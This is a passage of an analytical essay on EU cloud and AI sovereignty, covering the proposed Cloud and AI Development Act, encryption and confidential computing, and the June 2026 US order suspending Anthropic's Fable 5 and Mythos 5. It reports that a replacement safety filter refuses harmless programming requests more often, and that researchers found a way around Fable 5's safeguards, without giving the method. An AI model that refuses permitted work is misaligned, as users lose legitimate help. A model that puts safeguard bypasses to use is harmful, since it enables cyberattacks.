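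The Commission also wants Europe to have its own frontier models. Under Articles 8 and 9, it could give priority status to frontier AI projects that involve at least three member states. The EU would match or exceed the computing time those states contribute, as far as its capacity allows.

### Objections and the Commission's answers

European industry has mostly welcomed the proposal. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, wants sovereignty requirements to be "ambitious but proportionate" and expects operators to benefit because many sell cloud services. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, supports the aims and has proposed amendments to protect the integrity of the levels. Bitkom, the German digital association, asks in *Cloud AI Development Act* for openness to trusted partners without diluting the framework.

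The American technology industry objects to the whole approach. On the day the proposal came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, called it discriminatory and warned of severe market fragmentation (Peters 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). According to European Parliament Research, the American government has meanwhile put more pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules in general.

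The Commission cites trade law to answer the charge of discrimination. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, the EU has opened many public contracts to foreign companies, but the agreement allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public order. That is why so much of CADA depends on the phrase "public order". Warso and Irion would like to remove the public-order threshold or at least define it broadly, but removing it would weaken the Commission's legal defence. A broad definition might be safer, although the more contracts a state reserves for European-controlled providers, the harder it becomes to call each restriction necessary.

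The Commission adds that most public services will not need the highest levels and that level 3 is open to associated countries. These are fair points about levels 1 to 3, but its case is weaker on Article 32, which also requires buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to give credit for European technology and hardware. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this criterion, which could decide a close contest, although the Commission says it should never decide a contract. The criterion's purpose is to support European suppliers, which is harder to describe as protecting public order.

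The Commission claims the Act would reduce fragmentation because one EU framework would replace a growing number of national ones. That is right about the criteria but less certain about how states would apply them. Each state would do its own risk assessment, so a hospital in Lyon might need level 3 while one in Munich needs only level 2. The Commission's guidance and its power to correct a state's choice are supposed to limit such differences.

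### The file in Parliament and Council

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, have to agree on the same text. They have equal standing in the procedure, according to Parliament's summary of it. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of Parliament working on the proposal want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies while helping its own industry grow.

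The two members in charge of the file have written a draft report with amendments. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026), a sympathetic commentary from 8 December, describes the report as closing loopholes, making risk assessments more consistent and strengthening audits. Public authorities would have to justify choosing closed software, and private companies' obligations would move closer to those of public bodies. The Commission's version only invites companies in critical sectors to assess their own risks, although it could later make assessments compulsory.

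The draft report would also change the Commission's "AI first" principle, under which organisations should consider AI whenever they review how they work. The AI support centres that CADA would create in each member state would instead promote AI only where it is demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate to the user's needs.

The full Parliament has not yet voted on these changes. In the Council, the Irish presidency has produced two sets of amendments, but they were not yet public in early December, so it is hard to know whether governments want to tighten or relax point (g). Cattan urges Parliament not to fall back on the Commission's text or on what the Council seems to be aiming for.

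Even if legislators agreed quickly and the law entered into force in 2027, member states would have until 2028 to finish their first risk assessments. Public bodies whose cloud services fall short of the required level would have up to twelve months after that to move.

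## What encryption, local operators and disconnected systems protect against

An American-owned cloud could reach CADA's level 2 only with technical and corporate safeguards against its own parent company, and providers already sell many of these safeguards as "sovereign". Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told Latombe's inquiry under oath on 30 April 2026 that technology alone cannot solve the problem of foreign law, because encryption does not protect data from the CLOUD Act and protects even less against a cut-off (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

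He is right that no single technique solves both problems, but some of them do quite a lot against one.

### Storage in European data centres

The simplest safeguard is a promise about where data is processed. Microsoft, for example, promises to keep every stage of AI data processing in Europe, and is extending in-country processing for its Copilot assistant to 15 countries.

A promise to store data in Europe helps a European hospital comply with the GDPR's rules on transfers, and foreign police cannot seize disks from a Paris data centre. It does not protect against compelled access, because the CLOUD Act covers data that an American company controls anywhere in the world. Nor does it prevent a cut-off if administrators abroad can disable the service remotely.

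### Keys that the customer holds

Cloud providers routinely encrypt the data they store, but a provider that also keeps the key can decrypt the files for a court. The customer can instead control the keys inside the provider's key service, keep them on its own hardware outside the cloud, or encrypt files before uploading them. The last option is the safest, because the provider never has a readable copy.

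AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its European cloud states that most of its services support keys that Amazon cannot access, and that the company can answer legal requests only where it is technically able to. This argument works well for stored data. The US Justice Department describes the CLOUD Act as neutral on encryption, meaning that it does not require providers to be able to decrypt data. An investigator with a warrant for the Lyon hospital's archive would get unreadable files from Amazon and have to look for the key elsewhere.

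Encryption stops protecting data from the provider once the cloud has to process it. Strubel explained that processing requires the key to be in the cloud with the data, where the provider can access the key. Encryption can therefore protect a stored backup for years, but not a database that researchers query every day.

Customer-held keys do not prevent a cut-off either, since a provider can stop a service without reading the data in it. They also add a small risk, because the hospital loses its records if it loses its key.

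### Why a model has to read the prompt

When a doctor in Lyon asks a hosted model to summarise a patient's notes, her browser encrypts the text on its way to the data centre, and the provider may encrypt the conversation again when it stores it. In between, the model needs readable text, because encrypted text would produce a meaningless answer. Software splits the text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the model's weights, layer after layer. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on encrypted data, but these methods slow a large model down far too much for practical use.

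Encryption at rest protects the stored transcript, but the prompt is readable in the machine's memory for at least as long as the model takes to answer. Anyone who administers the machine may be able to copy it during that time. A hospital can store encrypted archives in an American cloud at fairly low risk, but it can't send prompts to an American model with the same protection. Unless it runs the model itself, it must either trust the operator or use hardware that keeps the operator out.

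### Isolated hardware and remote attestation

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts an area of memory and blocks access to it from everything else on the machine, including the virtualisation software and the administrators. Intel and AMD build this into server processors, and Nvidia introduced a version for AI accelerators with its H100 chip. An AI service needs both the processor and accelerator versions, because the isolated program on the main processor sends the prompt to the accelerator in encrypted form, and the accelerator prevents the rest of the machine from reading it while the model runs.

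The customer cannot inspect the chip, so it needs evidence that the isolation is real. Remote attestation provides it:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the isolated program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The customer's software sends the chip a new random number, so that the operator cannot reply with an old report.
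4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, the random number, the version of its own internal software, and a fresh public key. The private half of that fresh key never leaves the isolated area.
5. The customer's software checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of a program the customer trusts. It also checks a report from the accelerator.
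6. If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the isolated program can read it.

If every step works, the operator has nothing readable to hand over. Strubel does not think the technology is reliable or widely usable enough yet to replace trust in the provider. SecNumCloud therefore requires a European operator to protect the data from everybody else, but does not protect the data from that operator. Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty* describes a similar situation in the market, where S3NS already offered Nvidia H100 accelerators but its confidential virtual machines were still waiting for qualification.

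Published attacks support Strubel's caution. Since 2018, academics have repeatedly extracted data from isolated areas on Intel and AMD processors, often through flaws that the manufacturers then patched. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. They recovered keys that chips use to sign attestation reports, so a false report could pass the customer's checks, and they showed that the problem also undermined the protection on Nvidia's accelerators. The chipmakers do not intend these designs to stop physical attacks, but a cloud operator always has physical access to its own servers.

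However, it is unclear whether an American judge could order a company to attack its own hardware, which is different from ordering it to hand over a file. Confidential computing may therefore work better against an ordinary criminal warrant than its technical record suggests. I would rely on it much less against an intelligence agency that has the operator's help.

A fingerprint also identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. A program that copies every prompt to an outside log will still pass attestation if the customer has accepted its fingerprint. With a closed model, the customer usually can't read the code and must trust the developer or an auditor. The certificates come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. Attestation also doesn't prevent a cut-off, because the operator can still turn the machine off.

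### A European subsidiary: AWS European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud on 15 January 2026, according to its announcement, *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026). The first site is in Brandenburg, Germany, and the investment comes to €7.8 billion, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026). A German parent company and its three German subsidiaries run the cloud. One subsidiary employs the staff, another owns the infrastructure, and the third holds the certificates that prove the cloud's identity online. Operators must live in the EU, and Amazon is gradually requiring them to be EU citizens as well. The cloud's advisory board has five members, all EU citizens, and at least two are from outside Amazon.

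This structure is a weak defence against compelled access because Amazon.com, Inc. wholly owns the German parent company, as the blog european.cloud (2026) found in company records. The managers must act in the German company's interest and could refuse an instruction that broke European law. But German law normally lets the owner of such a company instruct and dismiss its managers, so an American court could reasonably conclude that Amazon controls the data.

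Amazon's stronger argument is that its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, gives its staff no way to read customers' data during processing. The security firm NCC Group confirmed this in a review of the design. That would protect prompts as well as stored files if the customer runs the model in its own virtual machine. But Amazon designs and updates Nitro, so the customer is trusting Amazon not to add a way to read the data. Section 702 also lets the government demand "assistance" from providers, and it is unclear how far that duty goes.

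The subsidiary helps more against a cut-off. The European cloud has its own accounts, billing, network connections and internet name servers, and Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* describes a design that could keep running "indefinitely" while disconnected from the rest of the world. Graham Turner reported for the news site Digit that Amazon has said the service could also continue if the United States imposed restrictions. In the worst case, the service would be "starved" of updates and support, european.cloud expects. Amazon has promised its European staff a copy of the source code, which would help, but a small team would struggle to maintain software that thousands of engineers wrote.

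If Washington ordered Amazon to stop the service itself, the outcome would depend much more on whether the German managers obeyed Amazon than on the independent network, though nobody has tested this.

### European operators of American software: S3NS, Bleu and Delos

When a European-owned company operates the cloud, an American supplier provides the software but has no role in running it. ANSSI requires this separation and limits on foreign ownership for SecNumCloud.

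At S3NS, Google sends each update to a "quarantine" environment that contains no customer data. S3NS's engineers open the program files there, run security checks, and compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's before releasing it to the environment customers use. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* puts the volume at about five million updated components a year. The engineers also have access to Google's source code. Strubel acknowledged that such inspection cannot find every vulnerability, but noted that S3NS checks Google's updates far more carefully than most French ministries and companies check Microsoft's, which install almost automatically.

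Bleu does something similar with Microsoft's Azure and Microsoft 365. Converge Digest reported that it originally planned to have its own staff and French data centres strictly separate from Microsoft's. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reports that Bleu became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. In Capgemini's *From policy to platform*, an interviewee from the venture prefers "trusted cloud" to "sovereign cloud", because in France a trusted cloud is one with the SecNumCloud qualification. Bleu was still working towards that qualification and expected it by the end of 2026, according to Thinkproject, a software company that plans to use Bleu. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, is the equivalent for Germany's public sector. Microsoft markets Bleu and Delos together as national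 partner clouds, ITmania reports.

This arrangement protects well against compelled access. An order to Google or Microsoft would reach a company that has no login and no copy of the data. The supplier could gain access through a malicious update, but it would have to get the update past the quarantine. An investigator could also go through the European owners, since Thales and Capgemini both have large American businesses, but would have to show that one of those businesses could open the French files.

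Strubel also thinks that the supplier cannot switch off a service it does not operate. What it can do is stop sending updates.

### Systems that run disconnected from the vendor

A customer can also install the vendor's software on its own machines and run it without a connection to the vendor. Google sells a version of its cloud for this, and Microsoft offers Azure Local for infrastructure, Microsoft 365 Local for office software and Foundry Local for AI. According to StorageNewsletter (2026), Foundry Local has the same models and tools as Microsoft's cloud service, so developers should not have to redesign their applications. Techzine's *Microsoft Azure Local, 365 Local generally available* reports that Foundry Local can run large models on the customer's own Nvidia hardware, connected or completely offline.

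The offline mode protects very well against compelled access because the patient's notes never leave the hospital, so Microsoft has nothing to hand over. A setup mistake could still expose data, for instance if a technician sends the vendor diagnostic files that contain some of it. The connected mode protects less well, and how much less depends on what the vendor can see and do through the connection.

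A disconnected system also keeps working on the day the vendor cuts off service, because it wasn't receiving anything from the vendor. The customer has to provide the hardware and staff and wait longer for new models, which a ministry of defence can probably manage but a town council probably can't.

### What happens when updates and licences stop

S3NS, Bleu and a disconnected server would all keep running after a cut-off, but they would deteriorate without updates. Chatelain asked Strubel how long a service could run without them. Strubel gave no figure, but said that security deteriorates quickly and that the situation would soon become untenable if Europe as a whole lost its updates. He thinks nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology.

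It's hard to say how long a system cut off from vendor updates would last, because its parts would fail at different speeds. Users would notice nothing on the first day. Within days, vendors would publish flaws and fix them for everyone else, and attackers could study the fixes to learn how to break into systems that had not received them. Strubel counted about 50,000 newly published vulnerabilities a year, after five years of growth averaging 18 percent, and said that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. A server on an isolated network would stay safe for longer than a public website.

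Licences and certificates expire on fixed dates. Microsoft has required the connected version of Azure Local to contact its cloud at least once every thirty days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer cannot create new ones. A fully offline customer avoids this check but is still bound by its licence. Hardware problems take the longest to appear, and they arise when broken parts need replacing or new chips need drivers.

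A more useful question may be whether the system stays safe long enough for the customer to move off it. The Health Data Hub plans to spend twelve to eighteen months leaving Azure, while Microsoft still supplies patches. A customer that began looking for a new provider only after a cut-off would have to make the same move without them.

Scaleway recommends open-source software because anyone may repair it, but all SecNumCloud-qualified clouds use some non-European technology, including operating systems and databases. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 28* (2026) records that Orange, one of Bleu's owners, depends on Oracle, Broadcom and Microsoft, and has exit plans for only some of its suppliers. Open source also has risks. Strubel mentioned two recent cases in which attackers got into an open-source project and planted malicious code.

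### Microsoft and Mistral's "sovereign" AI

The partnership that Microsoft and Mistral expanded on 21 July 2026 combines several of these safeguards. Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could use Mistral's models in its cloud, in cloud-connected systems on their own premises, or in fully disconnected ones. It also added Mistral Medium 3.5, a general-purpose model, and OCR 4, which reads documents, to its AI platform. Belfiore reported that Microsoft had also committed several billion dollars to use part of Mistral's computing capacity in Europe.

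The offer falls short of ANSSI's definition of sovereignty to a degree that depends on which version the hospital buys. In Microsoft's public cloud, an American company operates the service and can be ordered to hand over prompts, even though the model is French. Connected systems on the hospital's premises come closer to meeting it, but ANSSI requires that a foreign supplier have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and this is difficult to show when the systems have a live link to Microsoft.

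The disconnected version meets the concern about access, since Microsoft never receives the prompts. ANSSI's other test, that the service can continue without its supplier, is harder to meet because a hospital cannot repair Microsoft's closed software and no other company can easily do so. There is also a formal obstacle, because ANSSI qualifies services that a provider operates, and the hospital itself operates a server in its basement.

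Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l’IA dans Azure en local*, concluded in October that Microsoft's local AI is useful for resilience but leaves the exposure to American law unresolved, and that Bleu is still the only sovereign option in Microsoft's range. For the fully offline mode this seems too harsh on compelled access and fair on cut-off, since American export controls could still stop Microsoft from supplying updates. Microsoft's own claims were more modest than the word "sovereign" suggests. It described the deal as one option among several, according to Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*

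After a cut-off, the model would keep giving answers of the same quality, and Mistral, as a French company, could probably still supply new versions. But Strubel pointed out that an AI model can't be fixed with a simple patch, because changing its behaviour means training it again. If someone discovered a way to manipulate Mistral Medium 3.5, a disconnected hospital would have to wait for a new version and then get it running on Microsoft software that might no longer be receiving updates.

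### Safeguards compared

The table assumes that the order comes from the United States and that the provider or its software supplier is American.

| Safeguard | Compelled access | Cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in European data centres | no protection | no protection | the order goes to the parent company |
| Keys the customer holds | good for stored data, none for prompts | no protection | the key must be present during processing |
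| Confidential computing with attestation | good if the hardware holds, including for prompts | no protection | physical attacks, and code the customer cannot check |
| European subsidiary (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | weak without technical barriers | survives a lost connection, untested against an order to stop | the American parent owns it |
| European operator with American software (S3NS, Bleu, Delos) | strong | keeps running, then deteriorates | depends on the supplier's updates |
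| Connected system on the customer's premises | partial | may lose functions within weeks | the live link to the vendor |
| Disconnected system on the customer's premises | very strong | keeps running, then deteriorates | updates, licences and a shortage of skilled staff |

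## Cutting off foreign users: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Until 2026, Europeans worried about a cut-off usually cited the case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and Khan was the first official listed. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that, after discussions with the court, the sanctioned official had lost access to its services, but denied ever stopping service to the court itself.

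Both accounts can be true, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, or what Microsoft would have done if the court had objected. In October 2025 Handelsblatt, a German newspaper, reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from a German state-owned company.

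Khan's case concerned one person whom the United States had named. The order of June 2026 applied to every foreigner in the world.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems.

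At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Amazon's researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government was concerned that it could help hostile users carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

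Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and said its other models were unaffected.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Fortune, 2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not cover Fable 5, the version ordinary customers used.

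Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July through its own website and API. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

To restore access, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing capacity for research. The new filter refuses harmless programming requests more often than the old one, so European customers got back a slightly more restrictive product, and their governments had no part in negotiating the terms.

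### A licence requirement by letter

American export rules work mainly through a public list of goods, software and technology that need a licence. Anthropic's models were not on it. The Biden administration had added the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule a few months later.

Commerce instead sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires, and Commerce does not publish it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters usually concern specific buyers, and calls the breadth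 of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

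Neither fits the order well. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That could justify a ban on Chinese and Russian users, but it is much harder to see how it justifies one on a hospital in Lyon, unless Anthropic could not tell the hospital from a Russian agency posing as one. Commerce may well have believed this, since people can hide their location and identity online.

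The interim-control power raises a procedural problem. In his *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before a technology becomes subject to control and, if not, on what basis it could skip that process.

### Whether remote use is an export

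The Commerce Department treated answering a question from a user abroad as an export of the model. When a nurse in Lyon sends a question to a model in Virginia, the answer crosses the Atlantic while the model's weights stay in Virginia.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling. The first is the model's weights, which are the easiest to defend as controlled technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them, who might include the people best able to fix the problem. The second is particular answers, because the regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The third is any use of the running model,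 which the June order controlled.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce itself took the opposite view, that giving customers remote access to software in the cloud is not an export as long as they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they remain on the department's website.

The rules for foreigners inside the United States cause further difficulty. Giving them controlled technology counts as an export to their home country, but only if the technology is "released". Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access, or briefly seeing an item, is not necessarily a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Users of Fable 5 never see its weights, architecture or source code.

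Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers execute. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet the rule on foreigners inside the United States does not treat handing over that version as an export. This is a good answer, though distilling a model may be easier and more useful than reconstructing source code.

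The theory about dangerous answers would avoid the problem, because an answer does reach the user. But Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone develop.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat it as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. Lawmakers sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has, so the bill is not conclusive, but together with the three opinions it makes Commerce's position look weak.

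### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A court might have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers and that the models were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

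Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether remote use is an export, so Commerce can use the same theory again.

This could easily happen again. A short cut-off will usually end before a court rules, and a customer's lawsuit loses its purpose as soon as service resumes. The developer would have a stronger claim, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. Bove noted that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the sale. Microsoft could sustain its long legal fight over the emails in Ireland because its service kept running.

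### The government's case

The government may have been right to act even if the order's legal basis is doubtful. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a reliable way to bypass them would be a serious problem. A rule that covered only the weights would not help, because an attacker can use the model's answers without them.

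Speed also mattered, because a technique for bypassing safeguards can spread online in hours, while a new regulation takes months. According to David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank sympathetic to the administration, emphasises that the controls kept adversaries such as China from using the models.

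Even some critics want the government to have a power of this kind. In its statement on the order, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, or one that another administration would have taken.

The weakest part of the government's case is its evidence for this emergency. Anthropic tested older and less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extremely strong. If that is right, attackers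 lost little in June because they could use another model, while people defending their systems lost a good deal. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the availability of similar capabilities elsewhere made the restriction hard to sustain. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods.

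The choice of target also raised suspicion about the government's motives. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext. Amazon, which reported the technique, had little reason to want Anthropic's best models offline because it is a major investor in the company.

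Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, did not help the government when he argued in October that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Congress wrote these laws to keep technology from foreign adversaries, not to discipline American companies. Using them for discipline would cut off foreign customers over disputes that have nothing to do with them.

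Several critics want narrower tools rather than a ban on such powers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard process for evaluating risks, and remedies proportionate to them. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a technical threshold in a temporary category of its control list, so every developer would know which models concern the department.

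### From one order to advance review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Agencies would use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government would then have 30 days to examine a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

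On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government approved a general release on 8 July.

Adam Conner argues that this amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step created a licence requirement, but the steps together did. The government now sets standards for new models, decides who gets early access and approves the general release, and other developers can see from the June order what may happen if they refuse. Conner returned to the subject in October in *The Many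 Open Questions* (2026), for the legal publication Lawfare. Whether this counts as licensing is partly a matter of definition, since no statute punishes a developer for skipping the review, but a developer that saw Anthropic lose its two best products in an evening would probably not feel free to skip it.

This view extends beyond the administration's political opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, describes an involuntary preapproval regime, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the executive order.

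How the system has worked since is hard to judge, because the administration finished the detailed framework in early August and did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an American legal group, has sued to obtain information about it. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that officials were still refusing. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a test of hacking skills would help people who want those skills. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, so that developers would know whether a review applies to them.

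For other countries, Conner's most important open question is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the framework stopped such testing, allied governments would depend on American assessments of models that their hospitals and banks use. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), published in the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, also treats the American review as a question of other countries' access and AI sovereignty.

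On 29 September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Better safety checks might make another emergency order less likely, but they would not give foreign customers warning of one.

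### What foreign customers lost

The order took Fable 5 away from customers everywhere, including those whose requests never left Europe. On the evening of 12 June, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Axios reported that the loss also held back the cyber capabilities of American allies. These allies waited longest for Mythos 5, because the exemption of 26 June covered only organisations in the United States. The French still could not use either model on 17 June, when President Trump met the other G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies in Évian, France.

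Most customers still had other options. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* noted that Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. Models from other American developers did too. Someone who used Fable 5 to summarise documents could probably switch the same evening, with some loss of quality. A company like Legion, which had built its product around the newest model, was more exposed.

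RANE warned that such restrictions could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. Eighteen days was probably too short for many customers to switch suppliers permanently, but foreign buyers choosing a model in July had a new reason to prefer one that the US government could not cut off.

The order also made it harder to see how a provider offering Fable 5 could reach CADA's level 2, because an auditor would have to believe that the American government could not interrupt the service.

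### What would have kept a European user running

A European data centre, customer-held keys or confidential computing would not have kept the Lyon hospital from losing access to Fable 5 if it had been using the model to summarise patients' notes in June.

A separate European subsidiary might not have helped much either. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud could probably keep running if it lost its connection, but in June the connection was working and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The cloud's German managers could have kept the model running only if they had a copy of the weights and were willing to defy both Anthropic and their American owner.

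A French operator such as S3NS would have had more freedom if Anthropic had given it a copy of a model, because the letter to Anthropic did not bind other companies. But American export rules can follow an American product abroad, including when one foreign company passes it to another, so Commerce could have sent S3NS its own letter. S3NS could have ignored that letter, but it would have risked penalties and perhaps the loss of updates from Google. French ownership protects an operator much less against export rules that follow the product than against an American warrant.

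A disconnected copy of Fable 5 on the hospital's own servers would have kept working, but Anthropic did not offer one. A hospital that ran Google's Gemini models offline could have kept using them after a similar order, at least until it needed a new version. An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would also have kept working, as would a Mistral model on a French cloud. In June, this security would have meant somewhat weaker answers all year round.

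The easiest precaution was to have a second supplier. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts and plan for suddenly losing an American model. For the hospital, this would mean testing its prompts on another model in advance and making its software easy to switch over. A second supplier would have worked in June because the order covered two models from one company. If Commerce restricted every leading American model at once, the hospital would need a European or open-weight model instead.

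In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements for Anthropic's models if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

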